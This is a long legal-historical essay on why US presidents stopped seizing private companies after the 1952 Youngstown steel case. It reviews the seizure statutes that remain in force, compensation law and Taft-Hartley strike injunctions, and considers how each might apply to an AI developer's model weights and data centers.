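# Why US presidents stopped seizing companies after the 1952 steel case, and what that implies for AI companies

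## How presidents seized companies before 1952, and what the Supreme Court decided

From the Civil War to the Korean War, US presidents took over private railroads, coal mines, arms factories and a mail-order retailer. They almost always did this in wartime, usually because a strike had stopped production or threatened to, and they later returned the property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), usually shortened to Youngstown. The ruling ended the practice. Later presidents who wanted something from an unwilling company had to use other means, and how far those means reach is now an open question for companies that build artificial intelligence.

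In a seizure, the government takes possession of a company's facilities and directs their operation without the owner's consent. Nationalization permanently transfers ownership or control to the state. Justice William O. Douglas drew this distinction in the steel case, and added that the government must pay the owner for the use of the property even when the taking lasts only a week or a month.

### What a seizure involved

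On paper the government acquired almost unlimited control of a plant. In most cases it then used very little of it.

*Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) describes the standard form of executive order from the Second World War. The president authorized a named official, usually the secretary of war or of the navy, to take possession of a plant and run it in whatever way he thought the war required. The official could hire workers, sell the product and exercise the company's contractual rights. But most of the orders also required him to let the existing management carry on "to the maximum degree possible". The company's own president or another executive often became the government's manager. A flag, some placards and a few officers on the first day were the visible signs of the seizure. The company's contracts stayed in force and it kept paying its taxes.

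Willcox and Landis thought wartime seizure was usually little more than a formal gesture, meant to coax both sides back to work in the name of the United States. Wartime strikers went back to work under government seizure in every case except the anthracite coal miners' strike in 1945. Patriotism was much of the reason, though, and Willcox and Landis doubted that the same symbols would bring people back in peacetime.

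The government influenced wages, mostly indirectly. Under the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 (the Smith-Connally Act), existing pay and conditions continued when the government took possession. Employees or the seizing agency could then ask the National War Labor Board, the federal body that handled wartime labor disputes, for a change, and the agency had to follow the Board's decision. Some companies were seized because they had defied the Board. In those cases the government's manager put into effect the order the owner had refused, and could pay overdue wage increases out of the plant's earnings.

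Seizure also made strikes and slowdowns illegal for as long as the government held the plant. Workers kept their unions and their right to bargain, and any individual could still quit. Officials could enforce the ban with court injunctions or criminal charges, and in a few cases they threatened to cancel strikers' draft deferments.

Seizure could favor companies over their workers, as it did with the railroads in May 1948. Truman ordered the Army to take over the railroads when contract talks failed, and a federal judge then held that the United States had become the railroad workers' employer and granted an injunction against a strike. The companies went on running the trains and collecting the profits. The unions complained, with some reason, that the government had taken control of the employees but not the revenues. Willcox and Landis agreed that this was unfair, but they still preferred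 seizure to the alternatives. They argued that an injunction on its own favors whichever side is content with things as they are, and that compulsory arbitration ends free bargaining. They wanted a properly drafted statute, with an outsider as government manager instead of the company's own executive.

When a few owners resisted, the government used its formal powers. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes the best-known case. Sewell Avery, who ran the mail-order company Montgomery Ward, refused to renew a union contract or obey the War Labor Board, and the union struck in April 1944. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered his secretary of commerce to seize the Chicago headquarters. Avery would not leave his chair, so two soldiers carried him out of the building, and a photograph of it appeared on front pages across the country. A Gallup poll found that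 about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The government returned the company in less than two weeks, having learned that Avery could still manage most of its affairs by telephone. In December, after another strike, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities and held them until October 1945.

The episode suggests that seizure, even when the law permitted it, depended on managers who were willing to keep running the company. Without their cooperation, the government could occupy the building with soldiers, but it was left with a political problem.

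### How many seizures, and on what authority

The appendix to Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (1967), the standard source for the total, lists 71 presidential seizures. Most took place during the Second World War. Waxman and Weitzman count more than four dozen wartime seizures in labor disputes. In the first half of the century, most takeovers involved labor disputes that might affect military goods or energy supplies, according to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*.

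The legal basis for the seizures matters more for the later history than their total number. Justice Felix Frankfurter reviewed that basis in his opinion in the steel case and appended a list of past seizures. The Independent Institute, a libertarian research organization, used the list to count Truman's seizures at the end of the war and just after it. The table combines these figures with Willcox and Landis's account of the 1948 seizure.

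| President and period | Seizures | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, Civil War | Railroads in territory where fighting had cut off troop movements | His own order, which Congress later ratified |
| Wilson, First World War | 11 | Statutes, or at least a claim to act under them |
| Roosevelt, before June 1943 | 12 | 3 under existing statutes, 6 after Congress had declared war, 3 with neither |
| Roosevelt, from June 1943 | Part of the wartime total, including Montgomery Ward | War Labor Disputes Act |
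| Truman, April 1945 to August 1946 | 28 | War Labor Disputes Act in force throughout |
| Truman, May 1948 | The railroads | A 1916 wartime statute, usable because the war had not formally ended |
| Truman, April 1952 | Most of the steel mills | No statute |

These rows do not add up to Blackman's 71 because Frankfurter counted seizures of industrial facilities whatever their cause, while Blackman studied seizures in labor disputes.

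Congress had given presidents much of their authority to seize companies. Frankfurter found that it had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, each time with limits. Some of the laws applied only in war or for a fixed period. Others allowed a seizure only after the owner had refused a government order or negotiations had failed. The most heavily used of them, the War Labor Disputes Act, followed a wave of strikes. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* counts 1,200 between December 1941 and the late summer of 1942. The power to seize plants under the act ended in December 1946.

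In Frankfurter's view, only three earlier seizures resembled Truman's. They took place between June and December 1941, when the country was not yet at war and no statute applied. He thought three isolated cases in six months were far too few to establish a constitutional custom. He contrasted them with the 252 times over 80 years that presidents had temporarily withdrawn public land from sale or settlement, a practice the Court had accepted.

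His sorting is debatable, because presidents often claimed several kinds of authority at once. One wartime order by Roosevelt cited the Constitution, the laws in general, a section of the draft act as Congress had amended it in 1943, and his position as commander in chief. Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's attorney general, advised him that he could seize Montgomery Ward under either the 1943 act or the Constitution alone. Biddle also described the First World War takeover of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson as an exercise of inherent power, meaning authority that a president draws from the Constitution without a statute. Frankfurter answered with a 1919 War Department letter showing that the officials who took the factory believed they were acting under a statute. Frankfurter probably had the stronger argument. Still, a president looking back over the previous decade in 1952 would have seen dozens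 of seizures and no final defeat in court.

### The steel case

The steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on a new contract in late 1951, and a federal wage board's recommendations did not settle the dispute. A few hours before a strike was due to begin on April 9, 1952, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize most of the mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' presidents to run them for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, and the Supreme Court upheld his ruling by six votes to three on June 2. The union then struck for 53 days and settled in July on roughly the terms it had proposed four months earlier.

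Truman's order, which the legal website FindLaw reprints with the opinions, closely follows the wartime pattern. Managements were to continue their functions and could keep paying dividends. The order went further on wages than the 1948 railroad order, which had left existing terms in place while the parties bargained. Under Truman's order, Sawyer was to set the terms of employment.

Instead of seizing the steel mills, Truman could lawfully have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to ask a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days. He disliked the act, which Congress had passed over his veto, and did not use it. His lawyers argued that the president had inherent power to seize the mills. Waxman and Weitzman found that Truman's lawyers had copied most of their constitutional argument, almost word for word, from the government's briefs in the Montgomery Ward litigation.

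Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court said that a president's power to issue such an order must come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Black found no statute that authorized it. Two laws let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it dismissed the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, as too slow for the crisis. While writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor emergencies.

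Because no statute authorized the seizure, the president's power to order it had to come from the Constitution. The government relied on his role as commander in chief, but Black replied that this role covers the conduct of war in the field and does not extend to taking private property at home to prevent a strike. The government also relied on the president's executive power and his duty to see that the laws are carried out. Black answered that a duty to execute the laws implies that somebody else makes them, and that Truman's order read like a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy, and authorized an official to write further rules. Black thought the earlier seizures were irrelevant because, even if other presidents had done the same without authority, Congress had not lost its power to legislate.

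### Jackson's three categories

Later judges and lawyers have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. The chief justice pointed out in dissent that Jackson had taken a broader view of presidential power when he was Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson now argued that a president's power varies with what Congress has done about the same subject, and he sorted the possible situations into three categories.

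A president who acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress is at his strongest, since he has his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions", and that anyone attacking it would carry a heavy burden. The second seizure of Montgomery Ward is an example, provided that one accepts the view of the federal appeals court in Chicago. That court decided that a statute about war "production" covered a company that mainly stored and shipped goods. (The Supreme Court never ruled on the point, because the government had returned the property by then.)

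Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight", and the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. Jackson's example was Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review his detention. The Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion but does not say who may order it. Lincoln did so on his own authority, despite judicial challenge, and Congress eventually ratified the suspension.

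A president is at his weakest when he goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, because he then has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress holds over the subject. As an example, Jackson cited Roosevelt's attempt to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which the Court had rejected as contrary to the policy of Congress. He put the steel seizure in the same category.

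The case depended on placing the steel seizure in this last category. No law said that the president may not seize a steel mill, and a defender of Truman could reasonably say that Congress had been silent. Jackson answered that Congress had laid down three procedures. The government could seize a plant that refused its compulsory orders, it could condemn property and pay for it, or it could use the Taft-Hartley procedure when a strike threatened the economy as a whole. Truman had used none of them. Frankfurter made the same point from the history of the 1947 act. The House had rejected a seizure amendment by more than three to one, and under the final law a president whose other remedies had failed was to report to Congress and leave the next step to it. Frankfurter treated that as equivalent to a written prohibition. His argument is strong, but it depends on the record of one Congress on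 one subject, and it would be much harder to make in a field where Congress has never considered seizure.

### What the ruling left open

Youngstown left Congress free to authorize seizures. Black wrote that the power of Congress to adopt such a policy was "beyond question". Douglas thought that only the branch able to pay for a seizure could authorize one, but he accepted that Congress might also approve a seizure afterward. A president could still take over a plant if a statute allowed it, and some seizure statutes remained in force after the case.

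Several justices also left open the possibility that a president could sometimes act without Congress. Frankfurter declined to give a view on a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. He also noted that the government had not relied on a declared war, because there was none. Biddle drew the same distinction ten years later, when he wrote that the steel dispute belonged to "the cooler issues of peace" and that the ruling's effect on presidents in future wars remained to be seen.

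The Independent Institute argued that only Justices Black and Douglas flatly rejected an inherent power to seize the industry, so private property was as exposed to emergency measures after the case as before it. This seems to me half right, because Congress kept all its powers.

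## Seizure laws that lapsed after 1952 and those still in force

Youngstown left Congress to decide when presidents may seize a plant, and Truman asked Congress for that power in a speech to a joint session on June 10, eight days after the ruling (Truman Library, 1952). The mills had shut down again, and he wanted a law that would let the government run them until the companies and the union settled. Special boards would determine fair compensation for the owners and fair pay for the workers, so that wages could rise while the government was in charge. Truman argued that both sides would have a reason to bargain, because the companies might receive less than their normal profits and the workers less than they thought they deserved.

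The Senate refused the same day, by 47 to 32, and then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead. It also voted down other seizure proposals, including one from Wayne Morse of Oregon that would have amended the Taft-Hartley Act to include a formula for seizing vital plants. Morse's proposal lost by 54 to 26 on June 11, according to Voteview's roll-call record, *82nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274*.

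These votes made it harder for later presidents to get around the steel ruling. The House had rejected a seizure power in 1947, and now the Senate had rejected one during a war, with most of the steel industry shut down. Opponents would cite both votes against any later president who claimed inherent power to end a strike by seizure. But both votes concerned strikes, and Congress had long treated a company's refusal to supply the armed forces as a separate problem. Three of the surviving seizure laws deal with such refusals.

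### The power that expired in 1953

Morse's amendment was attached to a bill renewing the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production for national defense. Truman signed the bill on June 30, 1952, hours before the act's powers were due to expire. The renewal extended a power to requisition property by one year.

That power came from Title II of the *Defense Production Act of 1950*. The president first had to find that the property was needed for national defense, that the need was too urgent to allow delay or the use of another source, and that he had exhausted all other means of getting it on fair terms. He could then requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, along with the materials or facilities needed to make, service or operate them. He could do this without a declared war, and even if the owner had not refused an order.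 The act gave former owners a chance to buy their property back once the need had passed, which shows that the government could take ownership as well as temporary use. In 1951 Congress added a separate procedure that let the government condemn real estate, including plants, through the courts. Truman's lawyers dismissed this procedure as too slow for the steel crisis.

The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953) ended the act's requisition power on June 30, 1953, the day they became law. The title on credit ended the same day. The titles on prices and wages and on labor disputes had already expired on April 30, while Titles I, III and VII continued until 1955. The requisition power ended about four weeks before the Korean War armistice, although *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) places the lapse after the war. Congress did not repeal the four expired titles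 until 2009 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*).

Of the seizure laws that lapsed, Title II was probably the most important for an AI company. Chips and servers are equipment, and a data center is a facility needed to operate them, so Title II would have covered an AI developer's hardware under a fairly ordinary reading of its terms. None of the remaining laws applies as well in peacetime.

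The lapse also affects how lawyers can read what is left of the DPA. Title I still lets the president "allocate" facilities on conditions that he sets, and a government lawyer might argue that this includes taking one over. But in 1950 Congress put allocation in Title I and requisition in Title II, and in 1953 it kept the first power and let the second expire. The lawyer could correctly reply that letting a power expire does not forbid it, but a court that accepted the broad reading of Title I would still have to explain why Congress wrote Title II.

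### What remains

Since 1952, no president is known to have taken over a company's plant under any of the surviving laws. The table leaves out the laws on foreign-owned property, which work differently.

| Law | When it applies | What the government may take | Last known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948 | At any time, after a company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order | The company's plant, mine or other facility | No seizure known; President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders in January 1991 |
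| Industrial mobilization power in Title 10, the military title of the US Code | War or imminent war, after a company refuses an order | Plants that make arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily do so | The same delegation |
| Naval procurement law of 1917 | War | Any factory, even if the owner has refused nothing | The same delegation |
| Transport power in Title 10 | War | Railroads and other transport systems | Truman's control of the railroads, August 1950 to May 1952 |
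| Section 706 of the Communications Act | For radio, war, threat of war or another national emergency; for wire, only war or threat of war | Radio stations and facilities for wire communication | Roosevelt's wartime orders, which Truman revoked in 1947 |
| Atomic Energy Act | After Congress declares war or a national emergency | Licensed nuclear facilities and nuclear material | None known |
| Ship requisition law of 1936 | After the president proclaims an emergency or a national defense need | Ships that are American-owned, US-registered or under construction in the US | Second World War |

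By 1991, the seizure clauses in the older laws served mainly as a threat to make companies fill government orders. The DPA had lapsed in October 1990, and Congress did not renew it until August 1991. In January 1991, days before the Gulf War began, Bush issued an executive order under the first three laws in the table so that departments could keep placing priority military orders. He delegated the power to place orders but kept the power to take plants.

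### Refusing a military order

The Selective Service Act is the only one of these laws that would let a president seize a plant in peacetime without proclaiming an emergency. It is also one of the two laws that Black mentioned in the steel case, noting that the government had not met their conditions.

Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president may place a compulsory order with a company able to produce "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy, if he decides that national security requires their prompt delivery. The company must put the order ahead of its other work and fill it on time, at a price that the two sides negotiate or the government later determines. If the company refuses or fails, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it. The government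 pays rent, and labor and safety laws continue to apply. Willful refusal is a felony, and the company's officers can be imprisoned for up to three years.

A separate clause lets the president require every steel producer to set aside the same percentage of its output for military orders, and seize the plants of any that refuse. This clause was in force in April 1952, but it did not fit Truman's problem, because the companies were willing to make steel and the workers were about to strike. Justice Tom Clark still voted against him, partly because the government had not tried to use the act.

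In 1973, Congress required the president to notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either chamber can block the order. Congress has never raised that threshold, which would be roughly $180 million at today's prices. The blocking vote is probably void, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. It is unsettled whether the waiting period would survive without the vote. If it did, a large order could take several months to become binding, since longer recesses do not count toward the 60 days.

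Suppose the president used this law against a US company that trains large AI models. The company's main asset is its model weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. It rents most of its computing power from cloud companies, and its staff can resign.

The Selective Service Act covers "articles or materials", and a model's weights are a computer file. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant physical things, not digital files. A court could read the word more broadly in the Selective Service Act where national defense is at stake. But Congress has since extended the DPA's allocation power from "materials and facilities" to "materials, services, and facilities", the wording Levin quotes, and has not added services to the Selective Service Act. A company that sells access to a model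 over the internet looks more like a provider of services than a supplier of articles or materials.

The purchase must also be one that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. A version built for classified networks might qualify, but it would be much harder to qualify the general model that the company sells to banks and schools. The law does allow seizure if a company fails to produce the "kind or quality" ordered. The government could argue that a developer fails to supply the kind ordered if it offers a model only with restrictions on its use. A court might accept this if the order described the unrestricted product precisely and the company could build it.

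Finally, the president may take only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. A developer that rents servers does not obviously have a facility of its own beyond its offices. The government could instead order computing from the cloud company, but if that company agreed to fill the order, the government could not seize anything, because the right to seize depends on a refusal. The government would then have the computers but not the developer's model weights.

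### Wartime powers over factories

The Title 10 power covers a wider range of orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, the president may order "necessary products or materials" from any company that usually makes them or could do so. Congress need not have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces, and there is no waiting period for large orders. If the company refuses, or will not sell at a price the ordering department considers reasonable, the president may take any plant that is equipped, or could readily be converted, to make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". He can use these powers only in war or when war is imminent. He would decide what counts as imminent, and judges would probably be reluctant to overrule him during a confrontation with another major power.

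An AI model might well count as a necessary supply for a modern army. It is less clear whether a data center is a "plant" equipped to "manufacture" one. Lawyers have had the same difficulty applying the DPA. Lawfare, a national security law publication, describes the DPA's main compulsory powers as designed for steel mills and tank factories.

The naval law of 1917, also in the U.S. Code, has the broadest language. In time of war, the president may requisition any factory for government use or operation, even if the government has no contract with it and the owner has not refused an order. A "factory" includes a building used for manufacture, assembly, construction "or any process". Read literally, that covers a data center. But a court would probably also consider the neighboring words, which include workshops, engine works and shipyards, and the law's purpose, which was to supply ships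 and war material. Even so, a developer that trained models for military aircraft during a declared war would have a weak case against requisition. The law also reaches people who lease or operate a factory, so renting the building would be less of an obstacle to seizure than under the 1948 act.

Congress last declared war in June 1942. Whether "time of war" includes an undeclared conflict depends on the statute. Military courts treated Korea as a time of war when they punished soldiers for offenses on duty, but in 1970 the highest military court held that only a declared war would allow a military trial of a civilian. A court reviewing a large-scale seizure of private property could reasonably follow the stricter reading. If it did, a seizure in an undeclared war would fall into the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest, because the president would have ignored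 the condition that Congress set.

### Communications, transport and power

Section 706 of the Communications Act has attracted more alarm than the factory laws. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes powers to control or close communication facilities in wartime or a "national emergency". The U.S. Code is narrower for wire facilities than this suggests. The president can control radio facilities in any national emergency, but can control wire facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. That power ends within six months after the war or threat does.

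The radio power dates from 1934, and the Department of Justice advised in an opinion that it would let the president take over the country's radio stations. Congress added wire facilities in January 1942. According to a congressional report on the bill, a similar power from the First World War was no longer in force.

AI companies deliver their services by cable, so the definition of wire communication matters. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines it as the transmission of writing, signs, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, including all facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A user's question and the AI's answer travel to and from a data center by cable. The government could call the data center incidental to that transmission, but the transmission is incidental to the computing, which is what the customer pays for. It would be much easier to argue that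 the definition covers the network links into the building.

Given a threat of war, the president could therefore probably use section 706 more easily to cut off a data center than to run the AI company inside it. Cutting it off might also cost the government less, because the section provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility but does not clearly provide it when the government only orders one to close. The owner could still sue under the Constitution.

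The radio clause is a weak basis for controlling computer chips, even though it mentions "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" and every chip emits some. Congress wrote the present wording in 1951 to deal with signals that enemy aircraft might use to navigate, and the power to close or control devices covers those useful for navigation at more than five miles.

The remaining laws reach an AI company only through its suppliers. The transport power, a descendant of the 1916 statute that Truman used against the railroads in 1948, covers systems that move troops and equipment. Ship requisition would matter only to a developer that kept its servers on a ship. The Atomic Energy Act provision that appears in the U.S. Code as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* lets the federal nuclear regulator order the operation of a licensed reactor, but only after Congress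 has declared war or an emergency. The Federal Power Act gives the president similar authority over licensed hydroelectric projects when he finds that the nation's safety requires it. The government could use either law to redirect the power supply of some data centers, but it would gain no right to the models.

### Companies with foreign owners

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president can block such property only after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The owner of blocked property keeps title to it but cannot sell, move or use it without a license.

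Blocking an organization's assets can stop it from functioning, even if it is American. In 2001 the government froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, saying that the Palestinian group Hamas had an interest in them, and a federal appeals court upheld the freeze in 2003. Several US AI developers have raised money from sovereign wealth funds in the Persian Gulf. A president could freeze such a fund's shares in a developer if he could connect the fund to a declared foreign threat. Freezing the whole company because of a minority shareholding would be a much larger step, and it would still not put officials in charge of the company's work.

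Outright confiscation has a stricter test. A 2001 amendment lets the president take ownership of foreign property when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreign persons, organizations or countries that he finds took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of frozen Iraqi government money.

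In a declared war, the older Trading with the Enemy Act goes further. In 1942 the government used it to take over General Aniline & Film, a US chemical and photographic company that officials traced to the German firm I.G. Farben, and did not sell the company until 1965. This was far closer to nationalization than any of the strike seizures, but it depended entirely on enemy ownership. The Act would therefore pose little risk to an AI developer owned mainly by Americans and citizens of friendly countries.

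### Staff who can leave

None of the seizure laws lets the government force a company's employees to stay. Under the Selective Service Act, the government can punish a company and its officers for defying an order, but not an engineer for resigning. Congress excluded employment contracts from the Defense Production Act's priority power in 1950, and that exclusion remains in force.

During a national railroad strike in May 1946, Truman tried to go beyond seizure by asking Congress for power to draft strikers into the Army. The strike was settled while he was addressing Congress. The House still passed his bill by a large majority, but the Senate removed the draft provision. No president has obtained such a power since.

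The government would probably have more trouble running an AI developer than it had running Montgomery Ward. With the weights and enough computers, it could keep operating an existing model for some time, but training a successor would depend on researchers whom competitors would be glad to hire.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and Douglas noted in the steel case that this duty covers even a short seizure. The main case on a seized business is *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). The government had taken over the company's mine, along with many others, from May to October 1943 to end a strike. It left the managers in place and argued that it hadn't really taken anything. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld an award of $2,241.26 for the part of the mine's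 losses that came from a wage settlement the government had imposed.

Five justices supported the award but disagreed on the reason. Black and three others thought that a government that runs a business takes its profits and must bear its losses. Justice Stanley Reed would have made the government pay only for losses caused by its own decisions. Since Black's view had only four votes, an owner could more safely rely on Reed's narrower rule.

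Two other cases matter for an AI company. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for most of the Second World War, and the Court held that the owner could also claim compensation for customers lost during the takeover. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, a holding that would very likely cover unpublished model weights.

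Suppose an AI developer has yearly revenue of $40 billion and yearly costs of $30 billion, mostly for rented computing. The government takes it over for 90 days and diverts so much capacity to military work that sales to other customers fall by 60 percent. After the government returns the company, a tenth of its business is permanently lost. These are round, invented figures, and the amount for lost customers assumes that a buyer would value the lost business at ten times its yearly profit.

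| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Normal profit for 90 days, as a rough measure of rent | ($40 billion − $30 billion) × 90/365 | $2.5 billion |
| Operating loss during government control | $7.4 billion in costs − $3.9 billion in revenue | $3.5 billion |
| Customers lost for good | $4 billion in sales × 25 percent margin × 10 | $10 billion |
| Total claim | | About $16 billion |

The first two items follow fairly directly from the cases. Under Reed's rule, the operating loss would count because the government caused it. The main dispute would be over the third item. The government would argue that the customers might have left anyway in such a fast-moving market, and that ten times yearly profit is a guess.

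The company would also wait for much of the money. An owner who rejects the president's figure receives 75 percent of it under section 706, or 50 percent under the 1917 law, and must sue for the rest. If the president offered only the $2.5 billion in rent, the company would first receive about $1.9 billion under section 706 or $1.2 billion under the 1917 law. The expense would do little to stop a president at the time of the seizure, because court judgments against the United States normally come out of a permanent fund and he would not need Congress to vote the money first.

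Unlike a mill or a mine, model weights can be copied, so the government could return a seized data center and keep a copy of the weights. The company could then argue that the government had permanently taken its most valuable trade secret, and claim the value of the model on top of the 90 days of rent.

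## Court orders against strikes, from Eisenhower to Bush

After 1952, presidents who wanted to stop a major strike usually asked a court to do it under the Taft-Hartley Act. Truman had used the Act nine times before he seized the steel mills. He used it again in December 1952, six months after Youngstown, against a strike at an American Locomotive plant in Dunkirk, New York, that made parts for the atomic weapons program. A federal judge granted the order in about two weeks.

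### How the procedure works

The act covers most private industry apart from railroads and airlines. The Congressional Research Service's *The UAW-Automakers Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023) describes its emergency procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The president concludes that an actual or threatened strike or lockout affects all or a substantial part of an industry and would "imperil the national health or safety".
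2. He appoints a board of inquiry. The board reports the facts and each side's position, but it may not recommend terms.
3. He may then direct the attorney general to ask a federal district court for an injunction. The judge has to make his own finding on the size of the stoppage and the danger.
4. If the judge agrees, he orders work to continue or resume. Both sides must try to settle with the help of federal mediators, though neither has to accept any proposal.
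5. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the board reports again and sets out the employer's last offer.
6. Within another 15 days, the National Labor Relations Board holds a secret ballot of the employees on that offer.
7. Within five more days the result goes to the attorney general, who must ask the court to lift the injunction. If there is still no settlement, the workers may strike, and the president reports to Congress with any recommendations he has.

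The three periods add up to 80 days, the longest an order can last. Courts have treated that limit as firm. In 1962 a federal appeals court refused to let a judge extend an order against Pacific seamen past 80 days, even though some of their voyages took longer.

Under this procedure the owners keep their property, their profits and their control over what they make, so the government owes them no compensation. The main burden falls on the workers, who cannot strike for 80 days and usually return to work on their old terms. An order can also end a lockout, in which an employer shuts out its workers to put pressure on them, but presidents have nearly always used the act against strikes.

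### The 1959 steel strike

The steel strike of 1959 is the closest comparison with 1952 because it involved the same industry and union. The companies wanted more freedom to change the crew sizes and working practices that the union's contracts protected. The union wanted higher pay and better benefits. About 500,000 steelworkers stopped work on July 15, and the strike closed roughly 85 percent of the industry.

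President Dwight Eisenhower was slow to step in. In June he had turned down the union's request for a fact-finding board, saying Congress had reserved such boards for national emergencies. On the first day of the strike he said conditions did not yet justify an injunction. A government survey of 31 industrial areas found 71,000 layoffs in other industries by mid-August, which officials considered fairly few after a month. By the end of October the figure had passed 132,000.

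Eisenhower appointed a board of inquiry on October 9, the 86th day after the strike began. Ten days later the board reported that it could not name any important issue on which the two sides agreed. The government went to court in Pittsburgh on October 20, and Judge Herbert Sorg granted the injunction the next day. Appeals kept it from taking effect until November 7, the 116th day, when the Supreme Court upheld it. The union telegraphed its members the same day to go back to work.

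Truman had acted before the 1952 strike could start. Eisenhower's method took 29 days from the appointment of the board to the return to work, and it began after steel users had gone without most of their supply for almost three months. But the courts upheld it, and unlike Truman's order, it kept the government out of the argument over wages. The 1959 order left the old terms in place, and the two sides disputed whether these included a cost-of-living raise of four cents an hour due in January.

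The injunction did not settle the dispute. On November 12 the union's wage committee voted unanimously to strike again if there was no agreement by January 26, when the order ran out. In December the chief federal mediator suspended the talks indefinitely, and the board's chairman said the two sides were further apart than ever. Vice President Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, and Labor Secretary James Mitchell then met secretly with both sides. Nixon warned the steel executives that neither party in Congress would take their side if a new strike caused a recession in an election year.

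The main companies and the union agreed on January 4, 1960, a week before the ballot on the companies' last offer. Workers got two general raises of seven cents an hour, the first delayed until December 1960, and the companies took over the full cost of employees' insurance. The dispute over working practices went to a joint study committee. The companies had held out for 116 days over those practices and did not get the changes they wanted. The injunction kept the mills running while politicians pressed the executives to settle, and its expiry date gave everyone a deadline, but the pressure that produced a contract came from outside the act.

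### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the injunction by eight votes to one in *Steelworkers v. United States* (1959). The union argued that "national health" meant people's physical health, while the government said it included the health of the economy. The Court left that question open. It found that the strike's effect on missiles, nuclear submarines, the space program and steel exports to military allies endangered national safety enough to justify the injunction.

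The union's best argument was that the order was too broad, because the government could reopen just the mills it needed. Only about 1 percent of the country's steel normally went to defense, and some 15 percent of the industry was still working. The Court replied that the act did not require the government to plan a partial reopening or to prove that one was unworkable.

Justices Frankfurter and John Harlan gave fuller reasons a month later. They wrote that a court is "not qualified to devise schemes for the conduct of an industry" to secure defense supplies. Choosing which mills to reopen would mean scheduling production of every specialized product months ahead, and dividing costs and orders within very large companies. They also thought that a judge who had found a national emergency could not refuse the injunction on the ground that he preferred another remedy. The union pointed out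 that the government could have used its powers under the Defense Production Act to relieve the shortages. Frankfurter and Harlan considered this irrelevant, because the government did not have to try its other powers first.

Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, would have sent the case back for more detailed findings. He said the record did not show which steel the armed forces lacked or which plants made it. If 5,000 or 10,000 workers could supply it, he saw no authority for ordering 500,000 back to work. He wrote that a judge who only stamped the attorney general's papers would be doing the work of "an IBM machine". Douglas was right that the evidence was thin. The government's affidavits described delayed projects in general terms, and the union had agreed to let the judge decide the case on affidavits. But there were strong practical objections to reopening the industry mill by mill,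 and the wording of the act gave his position little support.

Four justices from the Youngstown majority were still on the Court, and three of them, including Black and Frankfurter, now voted for the president. Their view of presidential power had not changed, but Eisenhower was using a procedure that Congress had written, and Jackson had considered a president strongest when acting with Congress's authorization.

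### What the orders achieved

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969) gives a chronology of each dispute in which a president used the procedure up to 1968. More than half of the 29 disputes involved dockworkers, aircraft and aerospace companies, or atomic energy plants. The government asked for an injunction in 25 and got one every time. It did not ask in the other four, in most cases because the workers had not left their jobs.

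In 13 of the 25 disputes, a strike had occurred and the two sides settled while the order was in force. Three more ended after the order expired, without another strike. In seven, the workers struck after the 80 days and settled only then. Six of these were on the Atlantic and Gulf docks. No strike occurred in the remaining two disputes.

The ballot on the employer's last offer was a failure. The labor board held 15 of these votes. Workers rejected the offer in 12, and the other three produced no official result. A union can treat such a vote as a show of strength, and its members have little reason to accept an offer when a better one may follow.

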